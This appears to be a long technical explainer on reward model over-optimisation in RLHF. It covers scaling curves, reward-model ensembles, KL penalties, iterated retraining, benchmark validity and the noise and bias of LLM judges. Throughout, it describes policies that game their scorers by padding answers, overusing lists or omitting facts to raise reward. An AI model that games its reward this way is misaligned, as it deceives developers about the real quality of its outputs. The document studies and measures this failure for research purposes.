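The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

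Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then predicted results well for up to 60,000.

One example uses the question of what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer described a tornado full of sharp debris, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The average over many questions follows the curve neatly, but individual questions don't. With 30,000 samples, the top answer to this one was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55.

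These experiments used small models from the GPT-3 family, and the gold model is only a substitute for people. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

### Why quality rises and then falls

Random error alone would not produce a peak. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise. Choosing the highest-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. When both follow a normal distribution, the share of the score gain that reflects a real improvement is

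$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If quality has three times the variance of the noise, 75% of any gain in the score is real. The score overstates the improvement, but quality keeps rising however far the optimisation goes.

For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give response length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. At first the policy adds useful detail, which improves the answers. Once the answers are complete, it adds padding, and the score still rises. Quality peaks when the harm from such features begins to outweigh the remaining improvements.

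This also explains why better reward models help. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they remained more reliable as the policy moved away from its starting point. More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a substantial improvement that four passes over the same data did not. To delay the peak, a developer therefore has to pay for a larger reward model or more labels.

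Perhaps surprisingly, a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. A 6B policy started out better than a 1.2B one and gained less from training, but both peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence.

### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models that look equally accurate can also make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size for each of several tasks. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data with different seeds. On Reddit summaries similar to the training data, the 3B reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

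Reward models with different pre-training seeds agreed less on new responses. When two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement, because the policy moved towards responses which that model scored highly. The preference data did not determine how a reward model should score unfamiliar text, so those scores depended on the random seed.

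An obvious response is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less influence. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues first had to add a loss term to keep the models' scores centred on the same point. They compared single reward models with averages of five, using each to choose the best of several summaries. The win rates are against summaries from the fine-tuned starting policy.

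| Scorer for Reddit summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One 3B reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

The wins were based on scores from a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. Ratings from a separate LLM judge also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did.

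Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove a mistake that they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained against an ensemble, every member rewarded the same bad habits, so the average did too. The share of the assistant's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting them wrong.

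The best ensemble also takes the most compute to build, because it requires five pre-training runs. Most developers start from a model someone else pre-trained and can only vary the fine-tuning, which helps less. Both kinds of ensemble run five scorers on every rollout. Five 8B reward models take 80 GB of memory when frozen, and scoring with them takes about as much computation as the rest of GRPO training for an 8B policy.

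### How much does a KL penalty help?

A KL penalty is the usual defence against both failures, and the evidence that it helps is stronger for collapse. For example, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that Llama models did not train stably on story writing without a KL penalty, so the researchers added a very small one, with a coefficient of 0.001. They used none for bug fixing.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no lasting benefit against over-optimisation. In their runs, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and a later experiment suggests that it does.

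In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies with several kinds of restraint, tuned the strength of each, and used early stopping in every case. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, compared the policies' responses with reference responses.

| Restraint during training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
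|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty raised the win rate at every size even though all the runs could stop early, so its effect here went beyond ending training sooner. Reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, let the policy move further from its starting point but gave mixed results in this test.

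Gradient regularisation did best. It discourages the policy from settling where a small change to its weights would sharply change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that true quality rarely changes so abruptly, so a narrow peak in the reward is probably a scoring error. The method computes the gradient a second time at slightly altered weights. In one set-up, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. However, the method does not protect against a broad scoring error, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, and could steer the policy towards one. The experiments only covered models with up to 3 billion parameters.

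Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. For example, the starting policy might produce a worthless response once in a billion tries, and the reward model might score it at 1,000. If the policy learns to give that response 1% of the time, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, because the other 99% of responses haven't changed, and with a coefficient of 0.1 the penalty is 0.015. The gain in reward far exceeds the penalty, even though the policy's responses are no better than before.

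Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found little sign of such extreme scores, so the problem is more a risk for other possible reward models than an explanation of known failures. They also proved that optimising with a KL penalty can work well when large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality. Real errors are probably related to quality, because features such as length affect both the score and the quality.

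Bounding the reward rules out the extreme case. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a version that uses the Bradley–Terry model directly. It compares the response's score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference responses to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

The result is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the new response beats a reference response. With one reference response that scores 1, a response that also scores 1 gets 0.5, a score of 3 gets 0.88, and a score of 9 gets almost 1. The policy gains 0.38 by going from 1 to 3 but only 0.12 by going from 3 to 9, so training pushes it much less toward extreme scores. The method needs scored reference responses for every prompt, and it gives a weak signal once the policy is clearly better than the references.

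A KL penalty can still be useful with a strong scorer. NVIDIA's next recipe, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), replaced the 72B reward model with a 235B model that reasons in text and compares every pair of responses. It also brought back a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03, to protect the policy's abilities in other areas, and trained for about 30 steps, down from about 800 in the earlier recipe.

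### Knowing when to stop

Quality usually improves before it declines, so a developer could avoid much of the damage by stopping training when quality peaks. The reward doesn't show when that happens, and regular human ratings are expensive. The size of the gradient is one clue that takes little compute to track. In an experiment without any restraint on the policy, Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow just as the policy began to exploit its scorer, an LLM judge.

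Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a warning signal into the reward model. They trained it to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps the information that helps predict preferences and discards the rest. In this representation, responses that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from those of the fine-tuned starting policy. The system flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would lie that far away, and a growing share of flagged responses is a sign that the developer should stop training.

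The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. Miao and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy more freedom than a KL penalty, which penalizes even harmless unusual word choices. The developer has to train this kind of reward model first, and may miss any exploit that looks ordinary in its compressed representation. Stopping training in time preserves the best policy so far, but improving it further usually requires collecting labels on the policy's new responses and retraining the reward model.

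## Why is it hard to iterate on a reward model?

A reward model becomes stale when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In each round of iterated RLHF, the developer therefore samples responses from the latest policy, collects preferences on them, trains a new reward model and optimises the policy again. Comparisons also get harder in later rounds. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that a better policy produces responses that are closer in quality, which reward models and LLM judges compare less reliably.

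Shorter rounds keep the reward model closer to the policy, but the computation adds up. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a periodic scheme they tested at Google DeepMind. After every 25,600 new labels, it trains both models again from their original starting points, using all the labels so far. If a developer splits $N$ labels into $n$ equal rounds, the amount of data processed is

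$$\frac{N}{n}(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{N(n+1)}{2}.$$

Eight rounds therefore take 4.5 times as much training as one round with the same labels, and 16 rounds take 8.5 times as much. Asghari and colleagues report that policies improve as the rounds get shorter, but that the approach becomes "computationally onerous".

### Scores change between versions

The developer also has to fit each new reward model into a set-up tuned for the old one. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a new version can shift all the scores for a prompt by any amount, and by a different amount for each prompt, without changing any predicted preference. The scale is less arbitrary, since a wider gap between scores means a more confident prediction, but retraining can still change it. Cleaner labels, easier pairs or more passes over the data can all widen the gaps.

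Suppose a prompt has two replies. Reply A keeps to a length limit, while reply B is better written but too long. Version 2 of the reward model happens to give each reply double version 1's score, minus 5.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of reply A | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| Score of reply B | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Predicted chance that people prefer B | 73% | 88% |
| Replies above a threshold of 1.5 | B | Neither |
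| Totals with a bonus of 1.5 for keeping to the limit | A 2.5, B 2.0 | A −1.5, B −1.0 |

Both versions rank B above A, but the average score for the two replies falls from 1.5 to −2.0. A developer who keeps only responses scoring above 1.5 would now discard both. The length bonus was large enough to put A ahead under version 1 but not under version 2, so training would start to favour replies that are too long.

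The KL penalty also weakens relative to the reward. If A's probability hasn't changed, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 cancels B's one-point lead once the policy is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference model to produce B. Under version 2, the lead is two points and the ratio rises to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million). The developer would need to double the coefficient to 0.2 to restore the old balance.

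GRPO avoids some of this retuning because it standardises the scores within each group. Both changes then cancel out, unless the developer adds a length bonus or another reward before that step.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) rescaled each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing models from different rounds. This removes an overall shift or change of scale, as in the example, but not shifts that vary by prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove those too. Rescaled scores can show where two versions disagree, but the developer needs other evidence to tell which one is right.

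### Does retraining stop over-optimisation?

Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of iterated RLHF, using prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A 7B "gold" reward model replaced human labellers, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these labels and used PPO to optimise the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran one set-up with four random seeds and the others with eight.

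Over-optimisation decreased across rounds when each one restarted from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The researchers also varied what they carried over from one round to the next.

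| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from every round, or everything | Pooling everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, the average or minimum of all versions' scores, or their averaged weights | Little difference with 70M reward models; combining scores helped more with 160M ones |
| Starting policy | Latest policy, a blend of the latest policy and its starting point, or the supervised model | The supervised model was most robust |

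Pooling gave the reward model more data as well as more varied data. By the fourth round it had 4,000 labelled pairs, compared with 1,000 from the latest round alone. Sampling from every round kept the total at 1,000 and did only slightly better than using the latest data, so the amount of data probably explains most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, which suggests that the first round here started with a very weak reward model. Because no run used all 4,000 labels in a single round, the experiment can't separate the effect of labelling fresh responses from the effect of having more labels.

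Continuing from the latest policy preserves the training from earlier rounds, including any bad behaviour the policy learned. Policies that had over-optimised badly did not recover, even with a newer reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety, because after so much training the policy rarely produced anything different that the new reward model could reinforce. Blending the weights produced steady average gains but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model discards the earlier policy training and keeps only the labels, which limits how far the policy can improve over many rounds.

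These models are tiny by current standards, but one configuration still took about 35 hours per seed on an A100, plus 18 hours for the gold model's evaluation, or 424 GPU-hours for eight seeds. The simulated labels are also more consistent than human ones, and people would probably disagree more often as the responses became closer in quality. Pooling data and restarting are sensible defaults, but the levelling-off after three rounds may not happen with a large model and human labellers.

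Repeatedly retraining a reward model may not make it stable. Ideally, it would reach a point where optimising a policy against it and retraining it on the results no longer changes it. Wolf and colleagues cite a proof that repeated retraining converges to such a point, but the proof assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. PPO doesn't guarantee this, because a slight change in the scores can make the policy answer very differently.

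### Why is accuracy a weak guide to the best version?

A benchmark is the quickest way to choose between two versions of a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about eight minutes to run on an 8B reward model. On most of its questions, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of using each model to choose the best of 16 responses.

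It was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8B policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table shows six of the runs.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the policy | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
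| Same model as the policy | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same model as the policy | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same model as the policy | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same model as the policy | Tulu, poor reward model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the broken reward model in the last row. But the reward models in the first and third rows scored 18 points apart and produced almost equally good policies after PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, apparently because it started from a different model than the policy did. Results were also worse when the prompts in the preference data differed from those in PPO training. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a successful reward model's recipe instead of downloading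 the finished reward model.

The PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any over-optimisation the reward model caused after that point. More accurate reward models may still have an advantage in longer runs, which this comparison wouldn't show.

Earlier studies also found a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions and got the best policies from moderately accurate reward models. They suggested that highly accurate reward models might cause overfitting. However, they used one dataset, and the reward models that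 judged the final answers were only about 70% to 78% accurate. In the NVIDIA experiments with larger reward models, by contrast, the more accurate ones also produced better policies.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a clearer explanation. Accuracy measures whether the reward model ranks responses correctly, while the policy also needs noticeable differences between their scores. A reward model could rank ten likely responses perfectly but score them all between 0.50 and 0.51, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the reward variance. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the policy, it equals

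$$\operatorname{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

They proved that the minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows in proportion to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times as long. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance without making the reward model better at separating responses, so they put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

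In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8B policy against several reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained some of the reward models on pairs from the starting policy, some on existing pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, and some on a mixture. They also built an artificial reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores while keeping the ranking.

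| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking with small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Despite its perfect ranking, the artificial model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation may not generalize, because the sample was very small and included the artificial model. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because errors in the reward model eventually lead to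 reward hacking.

Razin and colleagues showed that the best reward model depends on the policy, which makes iteration harder. A reward model that clearly separated the last round's responses may give nearly equal scores to the next round's. They also found that reward models with high accuracy on existing data but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A benchmark of other models' responses would still have favoured the UltraFeedback reward model over the one trained on the policy's own responses.

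Mistakes also differ in how much they matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed that a wrong score often does little harm if it is still below the policy's average, because training makes that response less likely anyway. Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first, though they can have more effect in a longer run. Scoring a common, mediocre response too low can even help, since the policy might otherwise settle on it before finding a better one. The paper used this analysis to weight ranking errors by their likely harm. The weighted measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. A short training run with each version of the reward model, followed by human ratings of the resulting policies, is slower than a benchmark but tests which version produces a better policy.

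### Updating the reward model during training

Developers can avoid some of the cost of full rounds by adjusting the reward model as the policy trains. The simplest option is to freeze the language model inside it and update only the reward head, the small final layer that produces the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a method called R2M. It adds a small attention module that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors the policy computes as it processes a response. Only this module and the reward head are updated.

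At each step, the reward model scores a group of responses and the policy learns from the scores. R2M then trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. An extra loss term encourages larger differences between the scores in a group, since they tend to bunch together late in training. R2M relies mostly on the original reward model at first and gradually gives more weight to information from the policy.

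The table gives win rates for policies trained with GRPO. The chat results come from AlpacaEval 2, with an adjustment for response length.

| Reward model during GRPO | Chat, 3B Qwen | Chat, 8B Llama | Summaries, 2.8B Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| More training beforehand, then frozen | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Reward head updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |
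| R2M module added but not trained | 17.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |

Updating only the head improved chat slightly but made the summaries considerably worse. R2M improved both, and Huang and colleagues report that it added little time or memory. In a similar set of runs, the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

R2M uses no new human labels, so its preference pairs contain whatever mistakes the reward model already makes. If padded answers get the highest scores, the next update may strengthen that preference. This didn't seem to happen with length, since the Llama policy's chat responses were shorter with R2M than with a frozen reward model. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and scorer trained together can converge on shared shortcuts if nothing outside the loop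 corrects them. The reward curve is also harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that R2M gave higher scores than the frozen reward model, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so the win rates are better evidence of improvement.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also avoids new labels, but it retrains the reward model on the original human preferences, giving more weight to responses that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This makes better use of the existing labels, but it can't make up for kinds of response that the dataset lacks.

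Asghari and colleagues kept collecting labels and updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64. Their full method, which also selects pairs where the reward model is uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained on 200,000 offline labels. Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reward signal. However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels, so training never had to wait for people. With human labellers, a run of 20,000 comparisons would pause for new judgements more than 300 times.

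## Are LLM judges a steadier signal than reward models?

An LLM judge avoids some of the retraining that makes reward models slow to revise. If a policy starts padding its answers, the developer can add a sentence about padding to the judge's grading prompt and use the revised prompt in the next training step. Judges that reason before giving a verdict also tend to handle unfamiliar responses better.

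LLM judges are noisier than reward models. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, while a judge's verdict can change with the order of the answers, the wording of the prompt or chance. These random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but consistent errors remain, and a policy can learn to exploit them in either kind of scorer.

### Unfamiliar responses

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of reward models' trouble with unfamiliar responses to superficial patterns in their training data, such as style, tense or format. A strong judge can reason about whether an answer is correct before deciding, which helps it rely less on presentation.

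*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests this directly with its Hard comparisons, in which the incorrect answer has the more appealing style. In slides from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Xu and colleagues compare one reward model with two reasoning judges on these questions. The table adds three newer reward models, with scores from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models.

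| Scorer | Type | Accuracy on RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 50.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, 2024 | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning judge | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning judge | 78.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model, 2025 | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model, 2025 | 86.5% |
| The same, with a 40-million-pair dataset | Reward model, 2025 | 93.5% |

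The 2024 Skywork model scored 89.0% on the Easy comparisons, where the correct answer also has the better style, but did worse than chance on the Hard ones. It had evidently learned to rely on style. The judges did far better without any training on preference pairs.

The newer reward models show that this weakness isn't inherent. The best one beats DeepSeek-R1 by almost 15 points, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its models also outperformed earlier reward models and LLM judges on average across seven benchmarks. The improvement probably comes more from better data than from size. An older 27B Skywork model scored only 42.1% on the Hard comparisons, about the same as a 9B model that *Patterning in Practice* trained on Skywork's earlier data.

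A reward model can therefore match a reasoning judge if its developers have enough varied preference data. Without that data, the judge's advantage depends on how unfamiliar the responses are to the reward model. Xu and colleagues trained their own reward model on a much smaller dataset and compared it with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The judge led by 5 points on RewardBench (92.3% to 87.3%) but by 20 on RM-Bench overall (88.1% to 68.0%). The reward model made more mistakes on pairs unlike its training data, so the researchers sent only those pairs to the slower judge.

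### Where a judge's noise comes from

The best-known source of noise in LLM judges' verdicts is the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

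Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for reliability when the researchers asked it the same questions again. A developer who checked only whether the judge repeated its verdicts would have missed the bias.

Answer order mattered more on harder questions. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became steadier. Models with built-in reasoning ran with it turned off, so these results may understate how well reasoning judges perform.

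If the training system randomises the order of responses, position bias becomes noise that the policy can't exploit. Length bias is more dangerous because the policy can learn to write longer responses. In this study, however, none of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers, at least with the one grading prompt tested.

An LLM judge usually picks its words partly at random, so its verdict on the same pair of answers can change from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. Most pairs were fairly stable, but about 28% had a disagreement rate above 20%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token, reduced the inconsistency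 but didn't eliminate it.

These figures are probably higher than a typical training run would produce, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, with average grades of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and varied their order between repeats. Disagreement over two equally good answers also does less harm than disagreement over a good one and a bad one.

Rewording the grading prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the questions, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Developers can revise a judge by editing its instructions, but an edit meant to discourage padding may also change unrelated verdicts, so they need to test the new prompt on a fixed set of responses before using it.

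A judge hosted by another company can change even if the developer changes nothing. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models silently, although the paper doesn't measure the effect. A silent update mid-run would be like switching to a new version of a reward model without knowing it. Running a fixed copy of an open model avoids this, but the developer then has to supply the GPUs.

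*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trained models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, left LLM judges out of the reward after finding that their verdicts changed with the order of the reviews and varied widely over repeated trials. It used a reward model to score the rebuttals instead.

### How tied scores weaken GRPO

Judges often give several responses the same score. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the judge marks each one true or false, only six different rewards are possible. A reward model's score can take almost any value, so exact ties are rare.

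GRPO learns from reward differences within a group of responses, so ties remove some of its training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight responses with the rewards below. The advantages follow from the usual GRPO formula.

| Number of responses | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.28 |
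| 1 | 0.0 | −2.56 |

Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs (53.6%) are ties. The policy still learns to avoid the worst response, but it can't learn which of the six best responses to favour. If all eight responses had scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the cost of generating and judging them would be wasted.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing how a judge reports its verdicts would help. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It normally wrote a critique of the response on one criterion, then a true-or-false verdict. They changed one part of this procedure at a time and graded the final policies with GPT-OSS-120B, making 16 comparisons for each change.

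| Change to the judge | Comparisons with the best result | Effect on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 10 of 16 | Fewer in all eight training set-ups |
| Verdict first, then critique | 12 of 16, against critique first and no critique | No consistent effect |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | More in seven of eight training set-ups |

Ratings helped mainly with the stronger judge, where they did better in seven of eight comparisons. With five criteria, they allow 51 different rewards instead of six. GPT-OSS-20B's measured accuracy fell with ratings in all four set-ups. These results fit the finding by Razin and colleagues that a policy needs noticeable differences between scores as well as a correct ranking.

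Putting the verdict before the critique helped the weaker judge most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small model may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that matches it. So asking for an explanation doesn't always improve a judge's decision.

Grading all the criteria in one call saves computation, but it can make a weak judge much less useful. In one set-up with the 3B judge, using a single call raised the share of tied pairs from 26.3% to 63.6%. The share of groups in which every response had the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, so about a third of the prompts gave the policy no training signal. GPT-OSS-20B was much less sensitive to the change.

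More ties did not always produce a worse policy. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without critiques in one medical set-up, 69.4% of pairs were ties, about twice as many as with critiques, but the policy scored marginally higher on the two medical tests. A tie wastes computation, but it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. If two responses are equally good, a tie is more accurate than the slightly different scores a reward model might give them. GRPO can magnify that arbitrary difference when it standardises the scores. Many of the differences between the policies were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the results support ratings and separate calls as sensible defaults but don't show a large benefit.

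### Similar judges can train very different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026), most directly tests whether reasoning makes a judge a better training signal. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge in place of people, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold reward model. They had the gold judge grade about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, then used the grades to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges.

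Some judges were trained to output a score immediately, and these work much like reward models. The others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. GRPO training then rewarded them for predicting scores close to the gold judge's, which mainly taught them to follow the required format.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for GRPO training, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B and ran for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. The training judge and the gold judge both scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

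Before any policy training, they had measured how closely the fine-tuned judges agreed with the gold judge on existing responses, using a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
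| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High by the end |

The agreement scores did not predict how well the trained policies scored. The two 4B reasoning judges were less than one point apart in agreement, yet only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that scored well. With rubrics, the 14B judge had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still over-optimised. The agreement test used responses that other models had written beforehand, so it had the same weakness as reward-model benchmarks.

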